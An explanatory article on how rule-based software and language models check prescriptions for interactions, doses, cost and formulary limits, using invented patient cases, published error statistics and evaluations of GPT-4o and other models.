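# How AI checks prescriptions for interactions, doses, cost and formulary limits

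## What a medication check needs to know

A medication check compares a drug order with facts about the drug and the patient, so that someone can stop a harmful choice or a wrong dose before the patient takes it. Pharmacists do this by reading the order and whatever part of the patient's record they have. Hospitals and clinics also use clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice when they make a decision. Most of this software applies fixed rules. In the past few years, researchers have begun to try language models on the same job. These are AI systems that answer questions and draft recommendations in ordinary words, and some also propose drugs.

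A patient may not get a medically sound prescription because the hospital pharmacy does not have the drug or the insurer refuses to pay for it. Patients also often leave without a drug when they learn at the counter that a month's supply costs a week's wages. A full check therefore needs information about supply and cost as well as medical facts, and these are usually kept in separate databases with separate owners.

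### One order, from prescriber to patient

An invented patient, a man of 82 who weighs 58 kilograms, has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart and can lead to a stroke. His doctor prescribes apixaban, a drug that slows clotting, by typing a medication order, which states the drug, dose, route and frequency. The order is for 5 milligrams of apixaban by mouth twice a day.

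That dose is right for most adults with his condition but too high for him. The licensed dose falls to 2.5 milligrams when a patient meets two of three criteria: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kilograms or less, or a high level of creatinine, a blood marker of weak kidneys. He meets the age and weight criteria, and the full dose raises his risk of bleeding. Software can catch the mistake while the doctor is still typing if the record has a recent weight in a field the program can use.

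If nothing stops it there, the order moves on. In a hospital, someone may copy it onto a chart or a request sheet. *Medication without harm* (2023), a World Health Organization policy brief, cites error rates from 15% to 70% for this copying. A pharmacist then reviews the order and dispenses the drug. This is a good place to catch the dose, though a high-street pharmacist may have only the prescription and the shop's own dispensing history, without the patient's weight or kidney tests. Dispensing can also introduce errors, such as picking the wrong box from a shelf of packs that look alike. Next a nurse gives the drug, or at home the patient takes it. A nurse who scans the barcodes on the wristband and the pack will catch a wrong patient or a wrong drug but not the wrong dose, because the pack matches the order. Finally, someone has to monitor the treatment, which for apixaban means repeating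 the kidney tests and lowering the dose if the kidneys weaken.

Checks at dispensing and administration mostly compare the drug with the order, so they tend to miss mistakes in the order itself. Consistent with this, Panagioti, Hodkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of preventable medication-related harm in health care*, pooled 100 studies of 487,162 patients for WHO and found that 53% of preventable harm arose at the ordering or prescribing stage and 36% at monitoring.

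English figures look at first as if they contradict this. Elliott, Camacho and Faria (2020), in *Economic analysis of the prevalence and clinical and economic burden of medication error*, attribute 54% of all errors to administration and only 21% to prescribing. But they count errors, most of them trivial, where Panagioti and colleagues count harm. Once the English count leaves out errors with little or no potential for harm, prescribing accounts for about 40% of what remains and administration for about 15%. (WHO's policy brief muddies the point by giving the 53% as a share of errors.)

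### The kinds of prescribing error

Dean and colleagues (2000) give a widely used definition of a prescribing error, which University of Leeds teaching material reproduces. An error occurs when choosing or writing a prescription unintentionally leads to a significantly higher risk of harm, or a significantly lower chance of timely and effective treatment, than accepted practice would. Undertreatment is therefore an error too. The man with atrial fibrillation could experience any of the main kinds of prescribing error.

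| Kind of error | How it could happen to him | Data that a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | The doctor orders 5 milligrams of apixaban instead of 2.5 | Age, weight, kidney function, reason for the drug |
| Interaction: one drug changes another's effect or blood level | He takes carbamazepine for nerve pain; it speeds the removal of apixaban from his blood and weakens his protection against stroke | Every drug he currently takes |
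| Contraindication: a condition that rules a drug out | He has a bleeding stomach ulcer | Diagnoses, allergies, recent events |
| Duplication | He is still taking warfarin, an older drug against clots, from a previous prescription | Current drugs, and what each one does |
| Omission | A surgeon stops his apixaban for a hip operation and nobody restarts it | What he took before, and why |

The data in the right-hand column are less reliable than they look. One study that WHO cites compared the drugs patients or their carers described with those on the family doctor's list or the hospital's discharge paperwork, and found a discrepancy rate of 24%. Even an interaction check that works correctly can miss an interaction if the list is incomplete. The program also has to recognize that apixaban and its brand name Eliquis are the same drug, which it can do only if both names map to one identifier.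 In the United States, RxNorm, the National Library of Medicine's standard set of drug names, provides that identifier.

Omission is the hardest of the five for software to catch because there is no order to inspect. The program would have to work out from the diagnosis and history that an order should exist. Pharmaceutical Press, a publisher of drug references, notes that omissions commonly occur at admission, transfer and discharge, when information gets lost between teams. Elliott and colleagues use an error rate of 20.8% for discharge prescriptions in England, compared with 9.0% for items that doctors prescribe during a hospital stay and 4.2% for items in primary care.

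### How much harm, and how firm the figures are

Panagioti and colleagues estimate that 5% of patients suffer preventable harm from medication, and that about a quarter of this harm is severe or life-threatening. The rate is 4% in high-income countries and 7% in low- and middle-income ones. An earlier round of the same review, with 81 studies, put the worldwide rate at 3%. Adding 19 studies raised the estimate to 5%, so it remains uncertain.

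Elliott and colleagues estimated that 237 million medication errors occur in England each year by multiplying published error rates by the number of opportunities for error, such as items prescribed and doses given. That total includes mistakes that a pharmacist or nurse caught in time, and the team had no data on how many reached a patient. They judged that 72% had little or no potential for harm, which leaves 66 million potentially harmful errors. Under other assumptions the total rises as high as 590 million, but the number of potentially harmful errors stays between 67 and 93 million. The 66 million estimate therefore depends much less on the assumptions than the 237 million, though people quote the larger number more often.

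The death figures come from separate data on hospital patients whose drug-related harm reviewers judged avoidable. In the main estimate, which counts only "definitely" avoidable harm, drug errors cause 712 deaths a year and cost the National Health Service (NHS) £98.5 million. A second figure, 1,708 deaths, combines 627 caused by errors in primary care with 1,081 to which errors in hospital contributed. Both totals include the 627, so adding them counts those deaths twice. WHO's policy brief and *Are electronic prescribing systems as safe as we think?* (Bone, 2026) both make this mistake. The hospital part of the 712 also rests on very weak evidence, a single death among 3,695 hospital stays. When Elliott and colleagues include possibly avoidable harm, longer admissions and a wider range of NHS services, the estimate rises to £1.6 billion and 22,303 deaths.

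International cost figures are no more consistent. WHO's safety campaign page, *Medication Without Harm*, puts the worldwide cost of medication errors at US$42 billion a year, or 0.7% of all health spending according to the policy brief. OECD's *The economics of medication safety* (2022) gives over US$54 billion for the OECD's own members, a few dozen mostly rich countries. The OECD total is higher despite covering fewer countries, so the two must measure different things; the OECD total covers avoidable admissions and longer hospital stays. For the United States, WHO stated in 2017 that medication errors cause at least one death a day, while Panagioti and colleagues cite 7,000 to 9,000 deaths a year. A broader measure is the cost of hospital admissions from all adverse drug reactions, including those where nobody made a mistake. *Breaking barriers* (2026), a report on a trial of a tool for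 spotting such reactions, cites £2.2 billion a year for the NHS.

Medication harm is clearly common, but estimates of it vary so widely that a fall in the national figures can't show that a new checking tool works. A study of such a tool therefore needs its own comparison group.

### Whether the patient can get the drug

Suppose the check worked and the order now reads 2.5 milligrams. Whether the man receives apixaban still depends on lists that other people keep.

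A formulary is a list of drugs with the conditions for using them, and hospitals and insurers each have one. A committee of doctors and pharmacists chooses the drugs a hospital stocks, often one or two from each group of similar drugs, because a short list is cheaper to buy and easier for staff to learn. If a doctor prescribes apixaban but the committee picked rivaroxaban, a similar drug, the pharmacist will probably suggest rivaroxaban as a therapeutic alternative, meaning a different drug that should treat the same condition about as well, unless the doctor makes a special request.

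An insurer's formulary lists the drugs the insurer will pay for. In the United States, a pharmacy benefit manager, a company that runs drug coverage for insurers, usually draws it up. The formulary sorts drugs into tiers, and patients pay least for preferred drugs and more for those in higher tiers. It may also set conditions, such as the insurer's approval before the first supply (prior authorization) or a trial of a cheaper drug first (step therapy). These conditions can differ between two patients who have the same disease and the same doctor.

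The hospital's list applies during the stay and the insurer's list applies afterward, so problems tend to appear at discharge. A man who started on rivaroxaban because it was on the hospital's list may have an insurer that prefers apixaban. Someone then has to switch him, which means a new order with the same risk of a wrong dose or of two blood thinners at once.

A drug can be on either list and still be out of stock. *The lives cut short by medicine shortages* (Bone, 2026) reports that drug companies send the UK government an average of four shortage warnings a day. The government also granted a record 254 price concessions in June 2026. A price concession is a temporary increase in what the NHS pays pharmacies for a drug that they cannot buy at the usual price, so it can be a sign of shortage. Interaction data from last year will still be mostly right today, but stock data may be useless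 after a month.

### What the drug costs, and to whom

Price is hard to check because the same drug has several prices. The list price is the one the manufacturer publishes, before discounts. In the United States it is usually called the "wholesale acquisition cost", a confusing name because not every buyer pays it. The acquisition cost is what a pharmacy or hospital pays for the drug. The out-of-pocket cost is what the patient pays. The insurer's net cost depends on rebates, which the manufacturer pays after the sale and whose amounts outsiders rarely see.

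In an invented example, drug A has a list price of $500 a month, and the insurer has made it a preferred drug in return for a $200 rebate. Drug B has a list price of $400, no rebate and a place on a higher tier. For simplicity, the pharmacy receives the list price for both. A patient on drug A pays a fixed charge of $40, and the insurer pays $260 after the rebate. A patient on drug B pays $90, and the insurer pays $310. Software that recommended drug B for its lower list price would cost the patient and the insurer $50 more each per month.

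Patients with the same insurer can also pay different amounts. Someone whose plan charges 25% of the price instead of a fixed sum would pay $125 for drug A. Someone who has not yet met the deductible, the amount a patient pays each year before coverage begins, might pay the full $500.

In England the 82-year-old would pay nothing, because prescriptions there are free from the age of 60, and the NHS would pay the whole cost. The UK government's *Short life working group report on medication errors* puts total NHS drug spending at about £16 billion a year, second only to staff. Warfarin would cut the price of his tablets, but it needs regular blood tests, so the NHS would spend some of the saving on clinic time and he would have to travel to the tests. A recommendation that calls a drug "cheaper" therefore has to state who saves money.

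### Rules and language models

A rule-based checker compares each order with a drug knowledge base, a curated and usually commercial database of interactions, dose limits and contraindications. For example, if an entry lists an interaction between apixaban and carbamazepine, the program shows an alert when both drugs are on the patient's list. The same input always produces the same alert, and a pharmacist can trace it to the entry that triggered it.

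A rule-based check fails when the patient is an exception that the rules don't cover. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Clinical decision support tools in pharmacy practice* describes a child with a rare kidney disorder who took potassium chloride to replace potassium lost in the urine. The prescribing system raised a high-severity alert because the order exceeded the maximum daily dose and frequency. The alert was correct under the rule, but so was the dose, which the child's specialists had planned around the losses. The article also warns that staff may take the absence of an alert as proof that an order is safe, when there may be no rule for it.

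Developers train a language model on a very large body of text by having it repeatedly predict the next fragment of a passage and adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then train it on example answers and people's ratings so that it responds usefully to questions. The model contains no table of interactions, so whatever it can produce about apixaban comes from patterns in the text, spread across those numbers.

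A language model can process a specialist's letter written in plain prose, so it could in principle account for the child's potassium losses without anyone having written a rule for them. But it can also describe a nonexistent interaction as fluently as a real one, and it can answer the same question differently when asked again. Its training text will not contain this morning's stock list or the terms of one patient's insurance. Developers can fill such gaps with retrieval, which looks up relevant records and adds them to the question before the model answers.

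### How to measure a check

Researchers score a checker with three measures. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that it flags. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value, the measure a busy doctor notices, is the share of its flags that point to a real problem.

Accuracy figures depend on what a study counts as a correct flag. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, on the records of 277 patients without giving it a drug reference to consult. The model detected whether a patient had any medication problem with 100% sensitivity and 83.1% specificity, but it found all the right problems and proposed the right remedy in only 46.9% of patients.

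Positive predictive value also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a checker with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity runs on 10,000 primary care orders. At Elliott and colleagues' error rate of 4.2%, 420 of those orders would be faulty. The checker would flag 378 of them, along with 958 of the 9,580 correct orders, so 28% of its 1,336 flags would be right. On hospital wards, where the error rate is 9.0%, the same checker's positive predictive value would be 47%.

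If the checker looked only for the most serious errors, an even smaller share of its flags would be right. Elliott and colleagues class fewer than 2% of primary care prescribing errors as potentially severe, so the 10,000 orders contain perhaps eight. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the checker would find seven of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. When so few warnings are right, clinicians get into the habit of dismissing them unread, which researchers call alert fatigue.

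## Rule-based alerts in electronic prescribing

An invented case shows how fixed rules work. A 74-year-old woman who weighs 52 kilograms takes 40 milligrams of simvastatin, under the brand name Zocor, every evening to lower her cholesterol. She also takes amlodipine for high blood pressure. Her doctor now orders the antibiotic clarithromycin for a sinus infection, 500 milligrams by mouth twice a day for 14 days. Clarithromycin can raise the level of simvastatin in her blood about tenfold, so the software should stop the order. To do that, it must first identify simvastatin as the active ingredient in Zocor.

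### From a brand name to an ingredient

Her record could describe the Zocor in several ways. A doctor may have typed "Zocor 40", or a pharmacy may have sent a National Drug Code, the number that identifies a manufacturer's product and package in the United States. Hospitals also use their own abbreviations. The National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Overview* lists five spellings of one painkiller tablet, among them "NAPROXEN 250MG TAB,UD". RxNorm groups such synonyms into one entry with one number. It also creates more general entries and links each complete product to them, so a program can trace the product a patient has at home to its active ingredient.

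| RxNorm level | Her cholesterol drug | The new antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredient | simvastatin: 36567 | clarithromycin: 21212 |
| Clinical drug (ingredient, strength and form) | simvastatin 40 MG Oral Tablet: 198211 | clarithromycin 500 MG Oral Tablet: 197517 |
| Branded drug (the same, plus the brand) | simvastatin 40 MG Oral Tablet [Zocor]: 152923 | none, because the order is for a generic |

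These are real identifiers. NDCList, a website that republishes the library's data, lists the simvastatin numbers on its pages *NDC to RxNorm Crosswalk 78206-181 Zocor* and *Simvastatin*, and the clarithromycin numbers on *Clarithromycin 500 mg Oral Tablet* and *Clarithromycin 500 mg 24HR Extended Release Oral Tablet*. A link marked "tradename_of" leads from 152923 to 198211, and further links lead through an entry for "simvastatin 40 MG" to the ingredient, 36567.

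An interaction check needs only a drug's ingredient, but a dose check also needs its strength, which is more easily lost when one drug code is matched to another. The NDCList crosswalk links the product code 78206-181 to eight RxNorm numbers because it covers every strength on the Zocor label, including an 80-milligram tablet that the manufacturer no longer sells. From that list alone, a program could determine that the woman takes simvastatin but not how much.

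*Utilizing RxNorm to Support Practical Computing Applications* (Bennett, 2012) describes building RxNorm into the record system of a US mental health provider that saw more than 75,000 patients a year. Staff typed at least two letters of a drug's name, chose from the suggestions, and then saw the drug's common strengths. They could enter an unusual dose by hand, but only in units that exist for that drug. The tool covered 18,708 medications. Many patients could not remember their dose, so the system had to accept a drug without one.

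RxNorm also excludes food and dietary supplements, so no checker will find grapefruit juice on a medication list. The exclusion hardly matters for most drugs, but it matters for simvastatin because grapefruit juice blocks the same enzyme as clarithromycin. According to the Zocor label, one ordinary glass almost doubles exposure to simvastatin, and three glasses a day of double-strength juice raise it 16-fold.

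### What clarithromycin does to simvastatin

Simvastatin blocks an enzyme that the body needs to make cholesterol. A different enzyme, CYP3A4, breaks down so much simvastatin in the gut wall and liver that less than 5% of a dose reaches the general circulation, according to Organon's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2023), the US label for Zocor. Clarithromycin disables CYP3A4, which lets much more simvastatin into the circulation and slows its removal from the body.

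Jacobson (2004), in *Comparative pharmacokinetic interaction profiles*, found that clarithromycin raised healthy volunteers' exposure (total blood level over time) 10-fold for simvastatin and 12-fold for simvastatin acid, its active form. Exposure rose more than fourfold for atorvastatin, another statin, and almost twofold for pravastatin. Bristol-Myers Squibb, which sold pravastatin, paid for the study. Still, the simvastatin figure is in line with Organon's own simvastatin label, which lists an increase of about 10-fold with posaconazole, an antifungal that also blocks CYP3A4.

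If exposure kept rising in proportion to dose, as Organon reports it does up to 120 milligrams, a 400-milligram simvastatin tablet would produce roughly ten times the exposure of a 40-milligram one. Too much simvastatin can damage muscle. In severe cases, called rhabdomyolysis, the damaged muscle releases proteins that can cause kidney failure. In trials of 24,747 people, muscle damage affected 0.03% of those on 20 milligrams a day, 0.08% on 40 and 0.61% on 80, so doubling the dose from 40 to 80 milligrams raised the risk more than sevenfold.

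Serious harm is nonetheless rare in ordinary practice, and studies disagree about how much the combination adds. *Statin toxicity from macrolide antibiotic coprescription* (Patel, Shariff and colleagues, 2013) compared statin users over 65 in Ontario who received clarithromycin or its relative erythromycin with those who received azithromycin, a similar antibiotic that does not affect CYP3A4. In the 30 days after the prescription, hospital stays with rhabdomyolysis were 2.17 times as common in the first group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.04 to 4.53, so the true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than fourfold. A later analysis of reimbursement data found similar rates of hospital admission and death among clarithromycin users whether or not they took a statin that CYP3A4 breaks down. An alert about this pair will nearly always correctly predict a rise in the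 statin's blood level, but most patients whose doctors dismiss it will come to no harm.

### The rule, and who supplies it

RxNorm records that Zocor is simvastatin, but not that simvastatin and clarithromycin are dangerous together. For that, the software needs a drug knowledge base, which hospitals usually license from a company such as First Databank or Medi-Span. Each company has its own codes. HelloPharmacist, a drug information website, lists one package of clarithromycin 500-milligram tablets under RxNorm's 197517, First Databank's ingredient code 006228 and Medi-Span's 03500010000320. RxNorm translates between such systems. It includes drug names from the commercial databases and from a Medicare formulary file, but not their rules.

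A simplified rule for the woman's case has two lists of ingredients, a severity and a message. If the new order contains an ingredient from the first list (clarithromycin, erythromycin, itraconazole and other strong blockers of CYP3A4) and her current drugs include simvastatin, the program interrupts the doctor and shows the message. The rule should also work in reverse, so that a doctor who adds simvastatin while a patient is taking clarithromycin sees the same warning.

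Whoever writes the rule has to choose how general to make it. Clarithromycin and azithromycin are both macrolide antibiotics. A rule against "macrolides with simvastatin" would be shorter and would always cover clarithromycin, but it would also warn against azithromycin, probably the first replacement the doctor would consider.

Organon's label rules out taking Zocor (simvastatin) with the antibiotic, but allows suspending Zocor until the antibiotic course ends. Two weeks without a cholesterol drug will do this woman very little harm. If the alert includes a "pause simvastatin for 14 days" button, the doctor doesn't have to choose between cancelling the antibiotic and dismissing the warning.

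RxNav, the National Library of Medicine's public tool for searching RxNorm, used to include a free interaction service that developers without a commercial license could call from their programs. The library discontinued the service on January 2, 2024, according to its *More Information* page. The service used the interaction dataset from the drug database DrugBank and a published list of high-priority interactions, to which the library had added CredibleMeds' list of drugs known to cause a dangerous heart rhythm. Those sources may still be available from their owners. Azithromycin, the obvious replacement for clarithromycin, is on the CredibleMeds list, so it can set off its own alert if the patient takes another drug on that list. The library still runs free services for drug names and classes, which can identify clarithromycin as a macrolide but don't cover its interaction with simvastatin.

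Many prescribers already know that clarithromycin and simvastatin interact. *Risk of Drug-Drug Interactions in Out-Hospital Drug Dispensings in France* (2019) found that pharmacies dispensed the two together about a quarter as often as their popularity would predict. One explanation in the study is that the French product information names both drugs in full, while for other interactions it names only a class. Many patients still received both, because the drugs are so common. An alert for such a well-known pair mostly catches lapses of attention, since prescribers can learn something new only from alerts about less familiar interactions.

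### Checking the dose

The clarithromycin dose is also too high for this patient, and no interaction rule will detect that. A dose check starts with fixed limits. For ordinary clarithromycin tablets, the usual adult maximum is 500 milligrams at a time and 1,000 milligrams a day. The order is exactly at both limits, so it passes. The daily limit catches errors that the single-dose limit misses. If the doctor had selected "four times a day" by mistake, each 500-milligram dose would have passed, but the daily total of 2,000 milligrams would have failed.

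Then come the kidneys, which remove part of the drug from the body. The US label halves the dose when creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter the blood, falls below 30 milliliters a minute. Software usually estimates clearance from a blood test with the Cockcroft–Gault formula:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kilograms ÷ (72 × blood creatinine in milligrams per deciliter), multiplied by 0.85 for women

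The woman's creatinine is 1.6, so her estimated clearance is 66 × 52 ÷ 115.2 × 0.85, or about 25 milliliters a minute. She should therefore get 250 milligrams twice a day, and the program should show a dose alert.

It will do so only if it has her current weight. Suppose the last weight in her record is 62 kilograms, from two years ago. The formula then gives 30.2, just above the cutoff, and the check allows the full dose. The screen would not show the doctor that the check had used an old weight. This mistake matters most for older patients who are losing weight, because the formula then overstates how well their kidneys work.

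Children's doses are calculated from body weight. The label dose of clarithromycin is 7.5 milligrams per kilogram twice a day, up to the adult dose, so a child who weighs 20 kilograms should get 150 milligrams each time. If someone enters the child's weight in pounds, as 44, in a field meant for kilograms, the program will accept doses up to 330 milligrams.

The woman's old prescription has a dose problem too. Organon's label limits simvastatin to 20 milligrams a day for anyone who takes amlodipine, and to 10 milligrams with verapamil or diltiazem, two other heart drugs. She has been taking 40 milligrams with amlodipine. A checker that examines only new orders would miss this. A simple rule that warns about amlodipine and simvastatin at any dose would flag her prescription, but it would also interrupt doctors whose patients take a permitted 10 or 20 milligrams. To avoid those false alarms,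 the rule has to check the dose as well as the drug pair.

### Why most alerts are false alarms

All the warnings due for this woman are justified, but on a busy ward they would arrive among many that are not. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 orders are harmful. The checker from the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, would flag 9 of the 10 harmful orders and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Only 9 of its 108 alerts would point to a real problem, a positive predictive value of about 8%.

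Greater sensitivity barely helps, since even a checker that caught all 10 harmful orders would raise the share of correct alerts to only 9%. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% would cut the false alerts to about 10 and raise that share to 48%. Commercial incentives probably favor more alerts, because a database company that leaves out an interaction may get the blame when a patient is harmed, while an unnecessary alert costs the company almost nothing.

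By the same arithmetic, a clinician who judged all 108 alerts perfectly would override 99 of them, or 92%. A high override rate is therefore appropriate for a checker like this and does not by itself show that clinicians are careless. But if they override 98%, they accept only about two alerts. Even if both are correct, seven of the nine harmful orders that the software caught still go through.

### How often clinicians override alerts

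*Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026), a study of Canadian hospital records, found that clinicians overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in 2023. Pharmacists saw the most alerts, ahead of junior doctors and senior physicians. The researchers checked 65 of the overrides by hand against patients' charts and confirmed 88%. They could not confirm the rest because some of the alerts were missing from the charts.

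Clinicians also override most allergy alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) examined 101,492 of them from 2023, an average of 11 for each patient who had any, and found that clinicians overrode 98.9%. More than half concerned opioid painkillers, and the recorded reactions were most often itching, rash or nausea. Itching and nausea are common side effects of opioids, so many of these "allergies" were probably not allergies. More worryingly, clinicians overrode 98.5% of alerts about reactions recorded as life-threatening. That is hardly lower than the rate for milder reactions, as one would expect if clinicians had stopped reading the alerts.

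Clinicians sometimes act on an alert even though they override it. In 42.8% of the allergy overrides, prescribers gave the reason that they had noted the problem and would take precautions. Some surely did, by watching the patient or adding another drug. Others may have picked the first option in the list to close the window, and the override data don't distinguish between the two groups.

Clinicians respond better to alerts that use more information about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined warnings for people whose genes make them slow to clear certain common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 (37%) of the 2,361 alerts shown from 2020 to 2024. Overrides depended mostly on the patient's history. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before,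 compared with about 4% when the patient had not. Presumably they expected someone who had already tolerated the drug to tolerate it again. The software in the study of allergy alerts applies the same idea by searching the record for signs that the patient has tolerated the drug.

In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), pharmacists reviewed one hospital's alerts. They rated the content of most as correct, and their main complaint was that many were irrelevant to the individual patient. Warnings about duplicate prescriptions were most often relevant, followed by those about poor kidney function. Fixed rules handle relevance badly, which is partly why hospitals in Singapore and China have tried language models alongside them. The hospital in the 2025 review instead turned off the pop-ups for several types of check and showed the results only when a doctor pressed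 a button. This spares doctors the interruptions, but a doctor who doesn't suspect a problem may never press the button.

Another approach is to vary how hard an alert is to dismiss. At the specialist hospital in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), pharmacists sorted the rules into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.91% of the 3,427 prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2% of 68,341, and reminders stopped 0.99% of 52,146. The high mandatory figure doesn't show that those alerts were right, since doctors can't easily click past them. A mandatory alert based on a mistaken rule would block the prescription for the child in the earlier example, who needed an unusually high dose of potassium. Reminders made up 42% of the alerts and changed almost nothing, so the hospital could probably have removed most of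 them without loss.

### Testing hospital systems

Override rates cover only the alerts that appear. Finding missing alerts requires entering dangerous orders on purpose, and the Leapfrog Group, a US nonprofit that grades hospitals, has run a test that does this since 2008. According to Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital downloads a set of invented patients and orders, enters them into its own prescribing system and reports which alerts came up. A hospital meets the standard if its prescribers enter at least 85% of inpatient medication orders by computer and its system produces alerts for at least 60% of common, serious prescribing errors.

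Some test orders need only basic software that compares two drugs, or checks one drug against an allergy or a single-dose limit. The woman's clarithromycin and simvastatin would fall in this group. Other orders, including those involving her kidney problem, need advanced checks that use laboratory results, age, diagnosis or the total daily dose.

The share of hospitals that met the standard rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025, according to Leapfrog Group's spring 2026 release, *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide*. Scores had improved more slowly in the decade before. The median rose from 53.9% to 65.6% over those ten years, according to Leapfrog Group's *JAMA Paper Using Leapfrog Data Finds 33% of Medication Errors are Missed* (2020), so the typical hospital's software still missed about a third of the errors at the end of that decade.

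The pass mark measures only sensitivity, so a hospital can raise its score by switching on more alerts, including ones its doctors will learn to ignore. The test also does not measure how real prescribers respond to the alerts.

Leapfrog also cites evidence that electronic ordering works in practice. In a 1998 study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, the rate of serious errors fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.9 per 1,000 patient-days. The 2026 release describes this as a cut of up to 55% in harm, which is a stronger claim because most errors harm nobody. The study is also nearly 30 years old and compared computer ordering with paper, so it provides little evidence about what a better set of alerts would add today.

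*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (2026) used the Leapfrog test to compare a commercial knowledge base in its original form with the versions that hospitals run. The two can differ because each hospital chooses which rules to switch on. The paper recommends that every hospital take the test at least once a year and report the result, and that AI tools that help with ordering undergo the same kind of test. In support, it cites earlier work in which hospitals that repeated the test scored better in later years than first-time hospitals. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because hospitals that choose to repeat a voluntary test may have been improving anyway. Testing each installation is still worthwhile, because a vendor's results for its database don't show what a hospital's own doctors will see.

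### Changing the default instead of warning

Software can also use defaults to prevent errors without interrupting anyone. A default is the value already filled in on an order form, or the option at the top of a menu, and many prescribers accept it unless they have a reason not to. Wang (2026) studied two defaults in the outpatient departments of a large Chinese hospital from October 2022 to July 2026. One filled in a conservative low dose. The other reordered the menu of routes, such as by mouth or by injection, to put those recommended in the drug's package insert first.

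Orders with a dose outside the permitted range immediately fell by 39.3% (uncertainty range 12% to 58%), and orders with the wrong route by 46.3% (21% to 64%). Both ranges are wide, but they exclude zero.

It is less clear whether the gains last. After the change, route errors grew by about 2.5% a month and dose errors by 0.9%. At that pace, route errors would return to their old level in about two years and dose errors in four to five. Doctors may have returned to old habits, but error rates at the hospital also vary with the seasons. After Wang adjusted for this, the change in trend was no longer statistically significant for either kind of error. The study also had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospital during that period could have contributed to the drop or the later rise. Wang advises hospitals to review their defaults on a schedule.

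A low default dose would have put the woman with the sinus infection on 250 milligrams of clarithromycin twice a day, which happens to be right for her kidneys. The same default might give too little to a patient with the same infection and healthy kidneys. That would also be a prescribing error, but a count of dose-range errors would not include it because 250 milligrams is within the permitted range.

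## Finding interactions with a language model and a drug reference

A doctor can also ask a language model whether clarithromycin and simvastatin are safe together, and it will probably answer correctly because the interaction is so well known. The review *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* reports that models did well on common interactions but failed on rare ones and on guidance newer than their training text, which are the cases where doctors need the most help.

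Models also make mistakes about facts that a simple table holds. Henry, Xu and colleagues, in *Large language models management of medications*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in the summer of 2025 to list every form and strength of 290 drugs sold in the United States. It gave a complete and correct list for 138 of them. Across the rest it left out 358 real products and invented 330. (It also made mistakes when it wrote out whole orders.)

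The usual remedy is retrieval, which developers call grounding when the model bases its answer on the retrieved text. Retrieval supplies missing facts, but in the same study it also made GPT-4o much worse at recognizing safe combinations.

### GPT-4o with and without a web search

Henry and colleagues wrote 83 medication lists of three to six drugs. According to Lexicomp, a commercial interaction database now sold as LexiDrug, 59 lists contained one interaction and 24 contained none. GPT-4o had to name the interacting pair or reply "No interaction". The team submitted each list five times without any lookup and five times with permission to run one web search. Without lookup, GPT-4o's answers varied across the five attempts for 33 of the 83 lists.

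The search raised the average share of correct answers from 54.7% to 69.2%. All of that gain came from lists with an interaction. On lists without one, the median share of correct answers fell from 100% to 40%.

| Lexicomp category | Lists | Right all five times, no search | Right all five times, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: monitor the patient | 30 | 7 | 19 |
| D: consider changing the treatment | 23 | 10 | 20 |
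| X: avoid the combination | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| No interaction | 24 | 15 | 2 |

The average improved because 71% of the lists contained an interaction. Based on the table, searching improves the average only when more than about 56% of lists contain one. A ward where each patient takes ten drugs may well exceed that level, but a family practice that checks short lists probably does not.

The searching version, gpt-4o-search-preview, is a separate model, so search may not explain the whole difference. Henry and colleagues suggest sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer the user seems to want, as a cause. But both versions received the same question, so sycophancy alone cannot explain why only one got worse.

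### How a lookup adds false alarms

Web search results are a more likely cause of false warnings. Medical writers seldom report that two drugs don't interact, so a search for several drug names returns mostly warnings. Suppose the woman with the sinus infection gets azithromycin instead of clarithromycin, and her doctor asks a model about azithromycin and simvastatin. The search will probably return pages about "macrolides and statins" that mainly concern clarithromycin and erythromycin. If the model applies the warning to the whole class, it will wrongly attribute the other two drugs' interaction to azithromycin.

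Longer drug lists make false alarms more likely. Three drugs form three pairs, but six drugs form 15. If a search produced a misleading warning for 5% of harmless pairs, independently of one another, 14% of harmless three-drug lists and 54% of harmless six-drug lists would get at least one false alarm.

An interaction checker also needs a threshold for how serious an effect must be to count. Lexicomp's editors have already decided which small changes in blood level to ignore. A web page may accurately describe one of those changes, and a model asked only whether there is an interaction has no threshold to apply. A prompt can supply one, as when Normand and colleagues told their model not to call for action on theoretical interactions with no clinical significance at the patient's doses.

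Retrieval can also remove false alarms if the software looks up facts about the patient. *Enhancing Medication Safety with LLMs*, by De Vito, Ferrucci and Angelakis, describes HELIOT, a system that retrieves drug leaflets and doctors' notes on the patient's past reactions. If the notes show that the patient has tolerated a related drug, HELIOT can downgrade or drop the alert. In 1,000 invented cases, it cut interruptive alerts by 50.2% compared with traditional software. The reduction in a hospital would probably be smaller because real notes are messier. Still, patient notes often give a reason to omit an alert, which general web pages rarely do.

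### From a drug name to a cited record

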